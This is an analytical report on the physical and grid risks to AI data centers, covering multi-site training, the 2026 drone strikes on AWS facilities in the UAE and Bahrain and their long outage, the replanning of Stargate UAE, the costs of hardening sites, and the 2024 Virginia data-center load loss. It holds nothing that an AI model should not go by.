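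The spare capacity can come from chips used for training. A company that trains on half its chips and serves users on the other half can pause training when a site fails and move users onto the training chips. The pause delays the next model, but customers may not notice. Nadella told Patel that Microsoft would use Fairwater for training, generating data and serving users. Microsoft designed the network to move such jobs between sites.

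Training is also becoming more like serving users. A growing share of it consists of a model producing text or attempting tasks, and researchers use the results to improve the model. Separate groups of chips can do this work, much as they serve users. Epoch AI modeled a pure pre-training run (the initial training on a huge body of text) because that is the hardest kind to spread out, so a real 10 GW program would probably be easier to divide.

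### Losing a site, or the link

Linking two sites can make a training run more fragile or more robust, depending on the software. Suppose each site is down for 1% of the year, independently of the other, and the link for 0.1%. A synchronous run that needs both sites and the link stops for about 2.1% of the year, or 7.6 days, while a run on one site stops for 3.7 days. A run that can continue on either site alone stops completely only when both are down, about an hour a year.

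If one site is lost, synchronous training can continue on the other, since each site already holds a full copy of the model, but engineers would have to restart the run there. Fayetteville would have about 63% of the pair's present computing capacity if Wisconsin were lost, and Wisconsin would have 37% in the opposite case. The decoupled method continues without a restart and also tolerates a slow or broken link for a while. However, it adds a dependence on the syncer, which the design assumes will survive when a group of chips fails. If part of the syncer were at the lost site, the run might have to go back to a saved copy.

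Microsoft has accepted some interruptions in exchange for lower cost. It says that reliable grid power at the Atlanta site let it do without on-site generation and battery backup for the AI chips, and that the site can reach 99.99% availability, or about 53 minutes of downtime a year. This trade-off is sensible for a training run that resumes from a saved copy, but less attractive for a synchronous run over several such sites, because an interruption at one site stops the run at all of them.

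Linking sites does not protect the buildings and chips at each one. If Fayetteville burned down, its owners would lose about $24 billion of them, based on Epoch AI's cost model. Dispersal would reduce that loss only if the owner built smaller sites, which a company worried about air attack would have a strong reason to do. Microsoft is using its link to add sites to a cluster while making each site bigger. Wisconsin's planned capacity is three and a half times Fayetteville's, so once it is complete, losing Wisconsin would remove more than three-quarters of the pair's power capacity.

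## The March 2026 drone strikes on Amazon data centers in the Gulf

On 1 and 2 March 2026, drones struck two data centers in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) that belong to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. Another drone landed near an AWS data center in Bahrain and damaged it. Iran was retaliating against Israel and several Gulf states for a US and Israeli attack on its territory. The three sites were ordinary cloud data centers, which run databases and software for other companies, not AI factories. According to Centrum.cz, a Czech news portal, this was the first military attack to physically disrupt a large cloud company's working infrastructure. AWS reported publicly on the attack for more than six months, so the case provides rare evidence of how such an attack affects a data center's users and how long repairs take.

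### The first three days

AWS first reported trouble in the UAE at 12:51 UTC on 1 March, late afternoon in the Gulf. For almost five hours it described the cause as a power issue, then wrote that objects had struck one data center at about 12:30 UTC, causing sparks and a fire. The fire department had cut power to the building and its generators, and AWS was waiting for permission to restore it. These details come from notices on AWS's status page (AWS, 2026).

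A second group of UAE data centers began to fail at 05:59 UTC on 2 March, 17 hours after the first notice. By 09:00 AWS was also dealing with a power failure in Bahrain.

AWS took a day and a half to tell customers that the cause was an attack, first mentioning drones at 00:19 UTC on 3 March. It then confirmed two direct hits in the UAE and a strike close to a site in Bahrain, and warned of a prolonged recovery, as Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) reported that day. The strikes damaged the buildings' structure and cut off their power, and in some cases firefighting caused water damage. The delay mattered because an attack may well affect sites many kilometers away, which a power fault in one building is unlikely to do.

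Little is public about the damage inside the buildings. Business Insider obtained an internal AWS document that, according to Centrum.cz, listed 14 server racks out of service in a Dubai building that took a direct hit, and five more racks affected. The document described the hit on a second Dubai building as indirect, whereas AWS publicly counted two direct strikes. Nineteen racks is few for a data center, and the count was probably early, since AWS later gave up on recovering anything that customers had stored only in one part of its UAE region.

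### How availability zones are supposed to work

AWS sells computing by region, and each region has several availability zones. A zone is one or more data centers with their own power, cooling and network connections, so a fire in one zone should leave the others running. The UAE region has three zones.

Zones in the same region are typically within about 100 km of one another, according to Centrum.cz. They must be fairly close because a database copied across several zones can't confirm a change until the copies agree. That delay hardly matters over 100 km, but over 5,000 km each message would take 25 milliseconds, which would badly slow a busy database.

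Databases are commonly set up to keep three copies of their data, one in each zone, and to accept a change once two copies have recorded it. If one zone fails, two copies remain and the database keeps working. If two zones fail, the software in the surviving zone cannot detect whether the others have stopped working or have only lost contact and are still accepting changes. It has to stop accepting changes, or the copies could contradict one another. S3, the storage service that many other AWS services depend on, has a similar limit. AWS designed it to survive the total loss of one zone.

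Computing capacity has the same limit. Three equal zones that each run at two-thirds of capacity can absorb the loss of one, but if two fail, the remaining zone can handle only half of the region's workload.

The design is good protection against accidents because accidents in different zones rarely coincide. Suppose that each zone has a 1% chance per year of a long failure, independently of the others. The chance that at least two of the three fail in the same year is:

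3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

That is about once in 3,400 years, and even then the two failures might not overlap. In a war, zone failures are no longer independent. If an attack gave each zone a 50% chance of damage, the same formula would put the chance of losing two or more at 50%. Both probabilities are illustrative.

On 1 March the design worked. S3 continued to operate normally after the first zone lost power, and AWS reported that customers who ran their applications across several zones were unaffected. But the extra demand put some strain on the other two zones, and AWS warned that new machines might take longer than usual to start. Customers also had trouble reassigning the internet addresses that led their users to machines in the failed zone. AWS fixed this at 02:01 UTC on 2 March, 13 hours after its first notice. The second zone began to fail four hours later.

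With two zones down, S3 failed at a high rate when storing and retrieving files. Customers could not start new machines anywhere in the region. The web console they use to manage their systems stopped working properly when they needed it to move their data out. AWS expected machines already running in the third zone to keep running.

### The services that stopped

The outage disrupted some banking operations, according to a person familiar with the situation cited by Reuters (Khaleej Times, *Amazon AWS unable to restore access to Bahrain*, 2026). Customers of Snowflake, which stores and analyzes data for other businesses, had trouble signing in and running queries, according to Snowflake's incident report, *AWS*. Careem, whose app offers rides, deliveries and payments, moved its systems to another region overnight. It announced the next day that its services were fully restored, according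 to Centrum.cz.

Kong, which sells software for managing traffic between computer programs, lost its Middle East service even though it had a backup region. By 3 March it had moved everything to the backup and almost all of it was working, according to Kong's *Major outage in Konnect Middle East region* (2026). But the backup was also in the Middle East. On 2 April Kong described the outage as indefinite and attributed it to the loss of AWS data centers in the region. The backup was probably the AWS region in Bahrain, which was failing at about that time.

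AWS's advice changed as the damage spread. On 1 March it told customers to use the other zones in the UAE. After the second zone failed, it told them to switch to another region. On 2 March it suggested restoring from remote backups, "ideally in Europe", and by 3 March it was urging everyone with systems in the Middle East to move them out.

How much a customer lost therefore depended mostly on whether it had a copy of its data outside the Gulf. Some customers may not have been legally allowed to keep one. AWS told customers choosing a new region to consider "data residency requirements", which are rules that keep certain data inside a country. A company bound by such a rule can spread its copies over three zones in the UAE, but a copy in Frankfurt may be illegal.

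### From hours to months

| Date (UTC) | Condition | AWS's estimate for recovery |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March, 14:09 | One UAE zone without power | Multiple hours |
| 2 March, 14:22 | Two UAE zones and one Bahrain zone impaired | At least a day |
| 3 March, 00:19 | Drone damage confirmed in both countries | "Prolonged" |
| 30 April | UAE region unreliable, Bahrain region unavailable | Several months |
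| 15 September | Data held only in one UAE zone or only in Bahrain unrecoverable | No date |

AWS first tried to work around the damage with software. It changed S3 to run on the remaining equipment, and by 3 March customers could store new files and read them back. Customers still could not read many older files, and AWS could not fully restore access to them without repairing the damaged sites.

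Conditions in Bahrain worsened while AWS was making repairs. Drone activity disrupted the region again on 24 March, and on 1 April Data Center Dynamics relayed a Financial Times report of another fire at a site linked to AWS, according to Centrum.cz. AWS says it lost a second Bahrain zone in April. That loss took the whole region offline. The closure of the Strait of Hormuz also made it slower and more expensive to bring in heavy electrical and cooling equipment.

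After that, customers who had stayed in Bahrain could not run their systems there, move them elsewhere or restore backups through MongoDB, a database company, according to its *Impaired Cluster Operations*. Most customers had left in time. AWS had begun recommending a move when the first zone was damaged in March, and Amazon wrote in an undated statement that a large number of customers were already running their systems from other parts of the world.

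On 30 April AWS suspended the related billing in both regions. On 15 September it announced that it could not restore data or systems that customers had held only in Bahrain or only in one of the three UAE zones (Help Net Security, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*, 2026). AWS wrote that the damage in Bahrain "exceeded what our regional and multi-AZ [availability zone] services are designed to withstand". It was still trying to recover data from the other two UAE zones, including the one it had described in March as operating normally. AWS did not explain what had happened to that zone since then.

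AWS promised an update on the UAE "in the coming months" and on Bahrain in early 2027. It has given no date for reopening either region, as Tom's Hardware noted in *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers*.

On 13 November, eight and a half months after the first strike, AWS still marked nearly every affected service in the UAE as disrupted. The Wall Street Journal had counted five restored services out of more than 130 in the UAE and five out of more than 140 in Bahrain, according to *İran, BAE ve Bahreyn'deki Amazon merkezini vurmuştu*, a Turkish-language article from the Iranian news agency ABNA. The five services that AWS marked as working in the UAE, including its content delivery network and its system for looking up internet addresses, operate worldwide and do not belong to the UAE region. By AWS's status markings, then, it had fully restored none of the services based there.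 But a service marked as disrupted may still work for some customers, and in April AWS wrote that some systems in the UAE were functioning normally.

Amazon's notices give no cost for the damage. Rallies' *Amazon Outlines $200B 2026 Capex Plan as AWS Absorbs $150M Drone-Strike Loss*, an investor summary, puts the loss at $150 million and describes it as uninsured. The figure is unconfirmed, but an uninsured loss would be unsurprising because property policies usually exclude war damage. If the figure is right, the loss equals about seven hours of AWS revenue at the annual rate of $184 billion that Amazon (2026) reported for the third quarter. AWS's sales grew by 39% that quarter, while both Gulf regions were still impaired. The $150 million would not include customers' losses, which could well be larger.

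### Whether Iran aimed at Amazon

Iran claimed responsibility and described its targets as Amazon facilities that supported US military activity, according to the Iranian news agency ABNA, citing Tasnim, another Iranian agency. Iranian state media also claimed the Bahrain site had been "destroyed", according to Tom's Hardware. AWS has confirmed the drone strikes and the damage, but in its notices it attributes them only to the conflict in the region and does not say who launched the drones or why.

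The pattern of damage supports the claim that Iran was aiming at data centers, at least in the UAE. AWS has only three zones there, so two direct hits on its buildings are very unlikely to be a coincidence. The March damage in Bahrain is weaker evidence, because the drone landed nearby and may have been meant for one of the other likely targets in a Gulf state that hosts American bases. The later damage in Bahrain makes an accident less plausible.

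Nothing in AWS's account confirms the claim about military work. Amazon sells cloud services to the US Defense Department, but that does not show that any of the work ran in Bahrain or the UAE. The users known to have lost service were banks and commercial companies. Iran would have a reason to make the claim even if it were false, because the laws of war allow attacks on military objectives and forbid attacks on civilian property. ABNA's article is also unreliable on points that can be checked against AWS's notices. It states that all three Bahrain data centers were wrecked, while AWS reported the disruption of two zones.

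Iran later singled out technology companies in public statements. In late March the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps named 18 companies as potential targets, according to EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026). They included large American technology companies and G42, the Emirati company leading a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. In October the speaker of Iran's parliament, Mohammad Bagher Ghalibaf, warned governments and funds in the region not to give money, land or energy to AI and data companies that he accused of aiding attacks on Iran.

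These statements are good evidence of a continuing threat but weaker evidence of the motive on 1 March, because Iran made them after seeing how much attention the strikes drew. Iran probably aimed at the UAE data centers, but it is unclear whether it did so because it believed they were doing military work or because it wanted to hurt the Gulf economies and an American company.

Repair crews also remain in danger. US Central Command reported shooting down two more Iranian drones launched toward Bahrain, according to The New Arab's November live coverage, *US says thwarted Iranian drone attack on Bahrain*.

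### What carries over to an AI factory

AWS's Gulf customers could easily replace their machines, but they could recover their data only if they had copied it. An AI developer can easily copy its models but would find its machines harder to replace. A model with 1 trillion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, takes up 2 terabytes, which a 100 Gbit/s connection can send to another continent in under three minutes. A saved copy of a model in training is several times larger because it includes the optimizer's records, but sending it would still take only minutes. A developer would therefore lose a model for good, as some AWS customers lost their data, only if it had failed to keep a copy elsewhere.

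Replacing the computing capacity is much harder. Careem could recover overnight because AWS had spare machines in other regions. An AI developer that lost Amazon's New Carlisle campus in Indiana would have to replace 818,000 H100-equivalents. Only two other known sites, Colossus 2 and Abilene, have that much, and both are already in use.

Replacing all the chips at the Abilene campus would take about nine months at the pace Oracle delivered them there in the summer of 2026, and the new chips would probably be diverted from other sites. Replacing any buildings would add to this, since the first one at Abilene took about 16 months to go from bare land to use.

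Even if the chips survived, a long repair would be expensive, because idle hardware keeps losing value. If the hardware lasts five years, the owner of a gigawatt data center left idle for the 257 days from the first strike to 13 November would lose about $3.7 billion, nearly 25 times the unconfirmed figure for Amazon's loss.

Zones up to about 100 km apart did not fail independently under attack, and the halls of an AI campus are usually within 10 km of one another. Moving to the next country was not enough for Kong, because Iran struck both the UAE and Bahrain, which are more than 400 km apart. The copies that survived were outside the conflict area. For an AI developer, the equivalent would be enough computing capacity on another continent, which costs far more than backing up a database.

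The strikes are a poor guide to how much of a gigawatt campus an attack would shut down. AWS does not publish the number of buildings in its Gulf zones, so the share it lost to each strike is unknown. A hit on one of the eight buildings at Abilene would directly destroy at most an eighth of the campus's chips. Whether the other seven could keep running would depend on the power, cooling and network equipment they share and on how long the authorities kept the site closed.

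US export controls could also make it harder to replace chips destroyed in the Gulf. Under a rule from July 2026, G42 and its subsidiary Core42 can buy advanced American chips without a license until 6 April 2027, according to EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war* (2026). Almost all of those chips come from Nvidia. If a strike destroyed a large stock of them after that date, the owner might need a US license as well as a place in Nvidia's queue to replace them.

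Work on more than $100 billion of large AI projects in the region has generally continued despite intermittent fighting and a sharp rise in insurance costs, according to EnterpriseAM's October report on Gulf infrastructure. Tahir Gok, a data center consultant quoted in the report, said that at the start of the year he would have called the Middle East one of the most robust markets, with more momentum than Europe. His advice in October was to "wait and see".

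## Stargate UAE: a five-gigawatt campus replanned after threats

Stargate UAE is an AI factory under construction in Abu Dhabi, with a planned capacity of one gigawatt. It is the first phase of the UAE-US AI Campus, a five-gigawatt project that the two governments announced in May 2025 and originally planned for a single site of 26 square kilometers. In April 2026, a month after Iranian drones hit Amazon's data centers in the country, Iran's armed forces named Stargate UAE as a possible target. By September, Emirati officials were revising the plan and would probably spread the remaining four gigawatts over a network of smaller sites, according to unnamed sources in a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*. The UAE has not announced a new plan.

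### One gigawatt and five

Press reports often confuse Stargate UAE with the larger campus it belongs to. Khaleej Times' *UAE, Saudi Arabia to add up to 3GW of data centre power* (2026) refers to a "5-GW Stargate UAE campus", although Stargate UAE is only a fifth of the campus. The headline of Stan (2026), *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre*, makes a similar mistake. Reuters gives $30 billion as the cost of the first phase, which its sources expect to go ahead on the present site. Officials may break up the rest of the campus, for which Reuters gave no cost.

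The governments broke ground on the first phase when they announced the campus and called it the largest such deployment outside the United States, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025).

The $30 billion probably includes the chips. At Epoch AI's general rate of $38 million per megawatt of IT power, it would pay for about 790 MW of IT power. If the advertised gigawatt is facility power, the ratio of facility power to IT power (PUE) would be about 1.27, which is within Epoch AI's usual range. At the same rates, about $20 billion of it is for servers and networks.

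### Builders, customers and investors

Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls G42, the Emirati AI company leading the project. G42's data center division, Khazna, is building the first phase. OpenAI and Oracle are to operate it, and Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank are partners. In return for access to advanced American chips, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and to invest in Stargate's data centers in the United States.

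Larry Ellison, Oracle's chairman, has promised that the finished gigawatt could connect every government agency and commercial institution in the UAE to the most advanced AI models. On 2 November 2026 OpenAI made agreements with the state oil company Adnoc, the state investor Mubadala and the Abu Dhabi government, according to Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi Crown Prince meets OpenAI's Sam Altman* (2026). Adnoc is to use OpenAI's models on computers inside the UAE. A government pilot that helps officials check food imports against the rules already runs on chips in the country.

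Abu Dhabi may also become one of OpenAI's larger investors. Bloomberg reported in October that OpenAI was talking to several UAE funds about anchoring a $30 billion funding round, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI’s Altman travels to UAE to sign energy, investment deals*. Altman attended an oil conference in Abu Dhabi the same week that ExxonMobil and Chevron kept their executives away for security reasons. OpenAI therefore has commercial reasons to stay in the UAE that have little to do with the site's safety.

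### Whether the first 200 MW is running

The first 200 MW was due in 2026. By 8 October it was almost finished, according to *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial*, an article in the Colombian newspaper El Colombiano. The article quotes an unnamed executive of a state AI company as saying that work "never stopped". EnterpriseAM reported on 26 October that Khazna had told Bloomberg it would deliver the 200 MW in the last quarter of the year.

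Neither G42 nor OpenAI appears to have announced that the 200 MW is running. The government pilot is weak evidence that it is, because OpenAI may be using chips in another Emirati data center. The 200 MW was close to completion in the autumn and may have opened since.

If the first 200 MW uses chips like those at Abilene, it would hold about 200,000 to 250,000 H100-equivalents, depending on whether that figure is facility or IT power. That is a fifth to a quarter of what Abilene has. The rating agency S&P expects the full gigawatt within about three years, according to Khaleej Times.

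### From the April video to the September report

Emirati officials began reviewing their plans soon after Iran started firing at its Gulf neighbors, according to Reuters' sources. In late March, the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps included G42 in its list of company targets. In April, Iran's armed forces threatened the campus itself in a video with a map that purported to show the site and the caption "Nothing stays hidden from our sight".

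The companies continued construction after taking measures to protect their workers at the height of the war, according to people familiar with the matter cited by the Saudi business newspaper الاقتصادية's *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026).

On 11 September Reuters reported on the revision after speaking to six people, including a US official, a Western diplomat and industry executives who knew about the discussions. Not all six supported every claim.

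| Reported change | People who told Reuters |
|---|---|
| The campus will probably become a network of sites across the UAE | Four of the six |
| The first phase continues on its site, with added protection | Two |
| The new design includes air defenses | Three |
| Blast-resistant concrete and extra backup power and cooling are likely | One |

Reuters also reported that officials were considering putting some facilities underground, and that the most sensitive data, such as the military's, might go into specially protected sites. It could not find out how close the government was to a final plan or how the changes would affect the cost and schedule.

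G42 replied that work on the campus was progressing as planned and that the details were "subject to continuous review" in line with security standards for critical infrastructure. This is consistent with the account of Reuters' sources, who said the first phase was on schedule and officials were redrawing everything after it. OpenAI said it was making good progress and did not address the replanning.

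The report is credible, but the plan it describes is far from settled. Four people described the main change, though they may have heard it from the same officials. The change also fits a wider shift in the country toward building underground. Three days later, *UAE infrastructure moves underground* (Warner, 2026) reported that parts of the project to move Dubai's main airport might also go underground.

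### Renewed threats in the autumn

On 12 October Mohsen Rezaei, secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, told Iranian state television that Iran would target American technology assets across the region if it was attacked again, according to PressTV's *If attacked again, Iran will target US tech assets, including data centers* (2026). The threat covered data centers, AI facilities and communications cables, according to UA.News' *Iran warns of possible attacks on regional data centers and cables*. Later that month Ghalibaf, the speaker of parliament, said a new "Persian Gulf Data Authority" would enforce his own warning to the region's governments.

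Rezaei repeated the threat in an interview that CNN published on 29 November, according to *Iran's Security Chief Threatens to Strike US Data Centres* (IBTimes UK, 2026). He claimed that strikes on data centers could cause the "greatest economic crisis of the century" (Cook, 2026, *Iran threatens US-owned data centers*).

That claim is not believable. S&P expects the UAE and Saudi Arabia to add 2 to 3 GW of IT power by 2030, less than 2% of the world's total according to Khaleej Times. About six analysts consulted by CNN thought sustained attacks would seriously harm the Gulf economies but not the American one, according to Știrile ProTV's *Iranul amenință centrele de date din Golf*. One of them, at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, expected the main damage to be to the Gulf's reputation as a safe place to invest, according to *Uvrhneme americkou ekonomiku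 do nové hospodářské krize, varuje Írán*, EuroZprávy.cz's Czech account of the same analysis.

The narrower threat, to damage data centers in the Gulf, is much more credible because Iran has already done so. But Gulf states have shown that they can intercept missiles and drones, as Gulf News' *Iran threatens to turn America’s AI boom into an economic nightmare* points out, so Iran may fail to hit a defended site. Rezaei made his threats conditional on new American attacks, which suggests that he means them partly as a deterrent. The risk to the campus therefore depends on decisions in Washington that its planners cannot control.

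### What a hardened building costs

Hardening a site can involve fairly cheap measures, such as nets that catch drones and equipment that jams their navigation, or more expensive ones, such as missile interceptors and underground halls. EnterpriseAM reports that G42 and Humain, Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company, have both announced plans to harden their sites but have given no details.

*Data centers are caught in the crossfire of the Iran war* (Jones, 2026) gives the most specific public prices for building data centers underground, all from Larry Hall, who owns Survival Condo, a bunker real estate company in Kansas. Hall estimates that a new data center in an underground, nuclear-hardened bunker costs more than $2,000 per square foot in the United States, twice as much as one above ground. A concrete shelter the size of an average data center, which Jones compares to a Manhattan block,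 might cost $200 million before energy, cooling or servers. It would take more than three years to build, compared with one and a half to three years above ground.

These figures are very rough. At $2,000 per square foot, $200 million buys 100,000 square feet, about half of a typical Manhattan block. The cheapest project Hall has priced was an existing bunker of 54,000 square feet for $45 million, or about $830 per square foot. Most of his clients want something smaller than an average data center. He also warned that building in the Middle East can cost more, depending on the terrain. Hall sells bunkers, though it isn't clear whether that would push his estimates up or down.

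Even so, the shell costs much less than the equipment inside it. At Epoch AI's rates, $200 million buys the servers and networks for less than 8 MW of IT power, while a single building at Abilene has 103 MW.

Whether the protection is worth buying can be estimated for a hall with 100 MW of IT power. The servers and networks would cost $2.6 billion. Building a data center in the UAE costs about $11 million per megawatt on average, according to the figures in Khaleej Times, so the building, with its power and cooling equipment, would add $1.1 billion. That makes $3.7 billion at risk. If a bunker prevented every loss that would otherwise destroy the hall, and the chips lasted five years, the extra cost would pay for itself when:

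reduction in yearly risk = extra cost ÷ ($3.7 billion × 5)

The extra cost depends on the hall's floor space, which is uncertain. The table uses two illustrative sizes at Hall's figure of an extra $1,000 per square foot, and a worst case in which building underground doubles the whole cost of the building.

| Assumption | Extra cost | Share of $3.7 billion | Reduction in yearly risk needed |
|---|---|---|---|
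| 100,000 square feet | $0.1 billion | 3% | 0.5 percentage points |
| 500,000 square feet | $0.5 billion | 14% | 2.7 percentage points |
| Building cost doubles | $1.1 billion | 30% | 5.9 percentage points |

The calculation leaves out the fall in the chips' value as they age, which weakens the case for the bunker because there is less to protect in later years. It also leaves out the bunker's protection of the next set of chips and the lost business it would prevent, both of which strengthen the case.

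The risk can only be guessed at. The six states of the Gulf Cooperation Council have about 115 data centers, according to a count by the market research company Arizton, reported by EuroZprávy.cz. Iranian drones damaged three of them in March, or about 2.6%. That was a year of war, and most years may not be. But Iran has singled out Stargate UAE by name, so its risk in a war is probably well above the average. With these numbers, an underground hall in the Gulf could be a good or a poor investment. In a country where the yearly chance of an air attack is one in a thousand, an underground hall would fail the test in all three rows.

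A bunker also protects only what is inside it. A data center needs electricity, cooling and network connections from outside, and it cannot run without them even if the building is undamaged. This is presumably why one of Reuters' sources expected extra backup power and cooling. Jones notes that bunkers also make maintenance and expansion harder. This is a bigger problem for an owner who replaces the chips every few years.

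The time needed to build underground is a bigger problem than the money. If officials approve underground sites at the end of 2026 and Hall is right about construction time, the first would open around 2030. S&P expects all of Stargate UAE to be finished before then. Until the first underground site opens, nearly all of the project's computing would be at the original site, with whatever protection the builders can add above ground.

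### What dispersal buys

The planned campus is about five kilometers across, so a single drone could not destroy it. Separate sites add protection against a failure of shared equipment or an order to close the whole area, and an attacker would have to succeed in several places to stop the project.

Dividing four gigawatts among four sites would give limited protection, because all the new sites would still be in the UAE, within reach of the same attacker. Each would also be nearly as large as Abilene is today, and more valuable because its chips would be newer. If war resumed, a loss of several billion dollars would still be possible.

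Copying data to another region is the cheapest way to protect it, Murat Kantarcioglu, a computer scientist at Virginia Tech, told Jones. But UAE law requires some data to stay in the country, according to Khaleej Times, and Adnoc's agreement specifies computing there. For customers bound by such rules, a second site in the UAE may be the only lawful backup, which makes it worth much more than its share of the computing suggests.

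### What dispersal costs

Each new site needs its own power connection, substation, cooling plant, fiber and guards. A campus that needs ten generators might keep one spare, for a total of eleven, while five sites that need two generators each would want a spare at every site, for a total of fifteen. If such duplication raised the cost of land, buildings and utilities by a fifth, it would add about $2.2 billion per gigawatt of IT power, or 6% of the total cost including chips. The one-fifth increase is a guess, but it suggests that spreading out costs less than going underground.

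Electricity supply may make it easier to disperse the campus. At full capacity, it could use power equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand, according to Zanon (2026), in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*. Several smaller connections might be ready sooner than one large enough for the whole campus. Getting consent is also less of an obstacle than in the United States, because the national security adviser controls the company leading the project.

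Spreading data centers across several sites, however, makes air defense harder, because interceptors are expensive and scarce and each protects only a limited area. A government can concentrate its defenses on one campus, but with eight sites it has to buy more or leave some less protected. It would need fewer additional defenses if the data centers were near places it already defends. The analyst Jesse Marks, quoted by Jones, argues that Gulf governments have long protected oil refineries and desalination plants and could extend that protection to data centers.

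Dividing a training cluster among sites can slow training, but sites within the UAE would be much closer together than Microsoft's two Fairwater sites. The work that OpenAI and its Emirati customers have announced is mostly answering requests, which is easy to divide. A company that wanted the campus for a single very large training run would be hurt more by the division, but nobody involved has announced one.

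### A wartime measure or a precedent

The decision to harden the campus looks specific to the region, a response to the threat to large buildings in the UAE rather than to anything peculiar to AI. Officials started their review when the missiles arrived, and they are considering the same treatment for an airport. Daniel Benaim, a former US deputy assistant secretary of state, told Reuters that every country in the region would look for ways to reduce the risk. Companies in the United States, China and Europe have already put data centers in old mines, caves and Cold War bunkers, but few are moving in that direction now, according to Jones.

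American developers are doing the opposite. OpenAI leased its 10 GW campus from SB Energy a few weeks before Reuters' report. John Bekisz, a data center security consultant, told Jones that protection against missiles "has not been the top priority" for the industry, which has worried more about car bombs and smuggled explosives. Those priorities make sense for a site in Texas or Ohio, given the break-even figures above, and Rezaei's threats concerned sites in the Middle East.

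Gulf states have to weigh the cost of protecting data centers against losing business. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a US think tank, told EnterpriseAM that hardening makes the economics of building there "much more challenging, or at least more uncertain". He opposed American companies building AI data centers in the region before the war, so he isn't neutral. But Tahir Gok, the consultant, has heard from several international developers that their boards have become more cautious about further investment. Egypt is trying to attract some of that investment. Spreading their next projects over more countries, instead of more sites in the UAE, would protect companies against a regional war better than any Emirati plan can.

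The idea that an AI factory is a legitimate target may spread beyond the Gulf. Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026) argues that the United States helped to make the Gulf sites targets by also using them for military purposes. The magazine belongs to the Quincy Institute, which favors a more restrained American foreign policy, and the evidence that Iran chose Amazon's buildings for that reason is thin. But any government that runs military work on commercial AI chips gives an enemy a reason to attack the building in wartime, wherever it is. Moving the military's data to separate sites, as Emirati officials are considering, would weaken the reason to attack the commercial sites, provided the enemy believed the data had been moved.

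## The 2024 loss of data center load in Northern Virginia

On the evening of 10 July 2024, a part failed on a transmission line in the eastern United States. Within 82 seconds, data centers drawing about 1,500 MW had switched to their own backup power. Nobody had attacked the data centers, and their computers probably kept running, but power stations on the grid were suddenly producing about 1,500 MW more than was being used.

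The main account is *Incident Review*, published in January 2025 by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the continent's grid. It gives the location only as the Eastern Interconnection, the linked grid that serves most of North America east of the Rockies, but its description of a high concentration of data centers in the area fits Northern Virginia. PJM, which operates the grid in all or part of 13 states and Washington, D.C., places the event in the area served by the utility Dominion.

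### Six voltage dips in 82 seconds

At about 7 pm, a lightning arrester, which protects a line from voltage surges, failed on a 230 kV line and caused a permanent short circuit, or fault. Protective equipment disconnected the line within 42 milliseconds. Utilities often set lines to reconnect automatically because many faults, such as those caused by lightning, last only an instant. This line was set to try three times at each end, and each attempt pulled the voltage down again because the fault was still there.

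| Dip | Seconds after the first | Length (milliseconds) | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 42 | The arrester failed |
| 2 | 0.5 | 66 | Both ends of the line reconnected |
| 3 | 15.9 | 58 | One end reconnected |
| 4 | 21.3 | 50 | The other end reconnected |
| 5 | 76.2 | 66 | One end reconnected |
| 6 | 81.7 | 59 | The other end reconnected |

During the dips, which together lasted about a third of a second, voltage in the area fell to between 25% and 40% of normal. The utility's equipment worked as designed and disconnected no customers. NERC found that the data centers' own equipment had taken all 1,500 MW off the grid, and that no other kind of customer was involved.

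About 1,260 MW, or 84% of the total load lost, disconnected at the third voltage dip and stayed off the grid for hours. The review's text places this at the third reconnection attempt, while its table of times shows the second attempt at one end of the line. The discrepancy doesn't matter much, because the data centers' equipment counted dips, not attempts.

### Why the grid needs a balance at every moment

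A grid stores almost no electricity, so power stations must produce what users draw, plus losses, at every moment. Their generators spin in step and keep the current alternating at 60 cycles a second (60 Hz). If users suddenly draw less, the surplus energy speeds the generators up and the frequency rises. If the frequency strays too far, generators disconnect to prevent damage, and these disconnections can turn one failure into a blackout.

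The frequency first changes at a rate that depends on the energy stored in the spinning machines:

change per second = 60 Hz × lost load ÷ (2 × stored energy)

If generators with a combined capacity of 500,000 MW stored enough energy to run at full output for four seconds, losing 1,500 MW of load would raise the frequency by about 0.02 Hz per second until control systems reduced the generators' output. During the 2024 event, the frequency peaked at 60.047 Hz and returned to normal in about four minutes. NERC judged the rise too small to cause concern.

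Voltage also rises when load disappears, because the lines carry less power. In 2024 it reached 107% of normal, and operators had to switch off capacitor banks, which support voltage when lines are heavily loaded. Neither effect did damage, but grid operators had planned for suddenly losing a large power station, not this much demand.

### Why the sites left together and stayed away

Data centers protect their computers with uninterruptible power supplies (UPSs), which take over as soon as the grid voltage drops. The common type uses batteries and returns the load to the grid once the voltage recovers, usually within milliseconds. Another type uses a heavy spinning flywheel to start a diesel engine. Staff typically have to return its load to the grid by hand, so a voltage dip lasting a twentieth of a second can take a site with this type off the grid for hours.

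Battery systems can also keep a site off the grid if the owner has added a scheme that counts voltage dips. A typical setting moves the site to backup power after three dips in one minute and leaves it there until someone reconnects it manually. A NERC (2025) slide presentation calls this "3 strikes you're out". The scheme makes sense for a single building, because three dips in a minute suggest that the supply is about to fail. But the line's reconnection sequence produced three dips in 16 seconds, and NERC attributes most of the loss to the combination of that sequence and the counting schemes.

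A small change to the settings would have kept the scheme from triggering. The times in NERC's table show at most four dips in any 60-second period, so a threshold of five would have been enough. The utility could also have spaced its attempts to re-energize the line further apart, but lines would then return to service more slowly after temporary faults.

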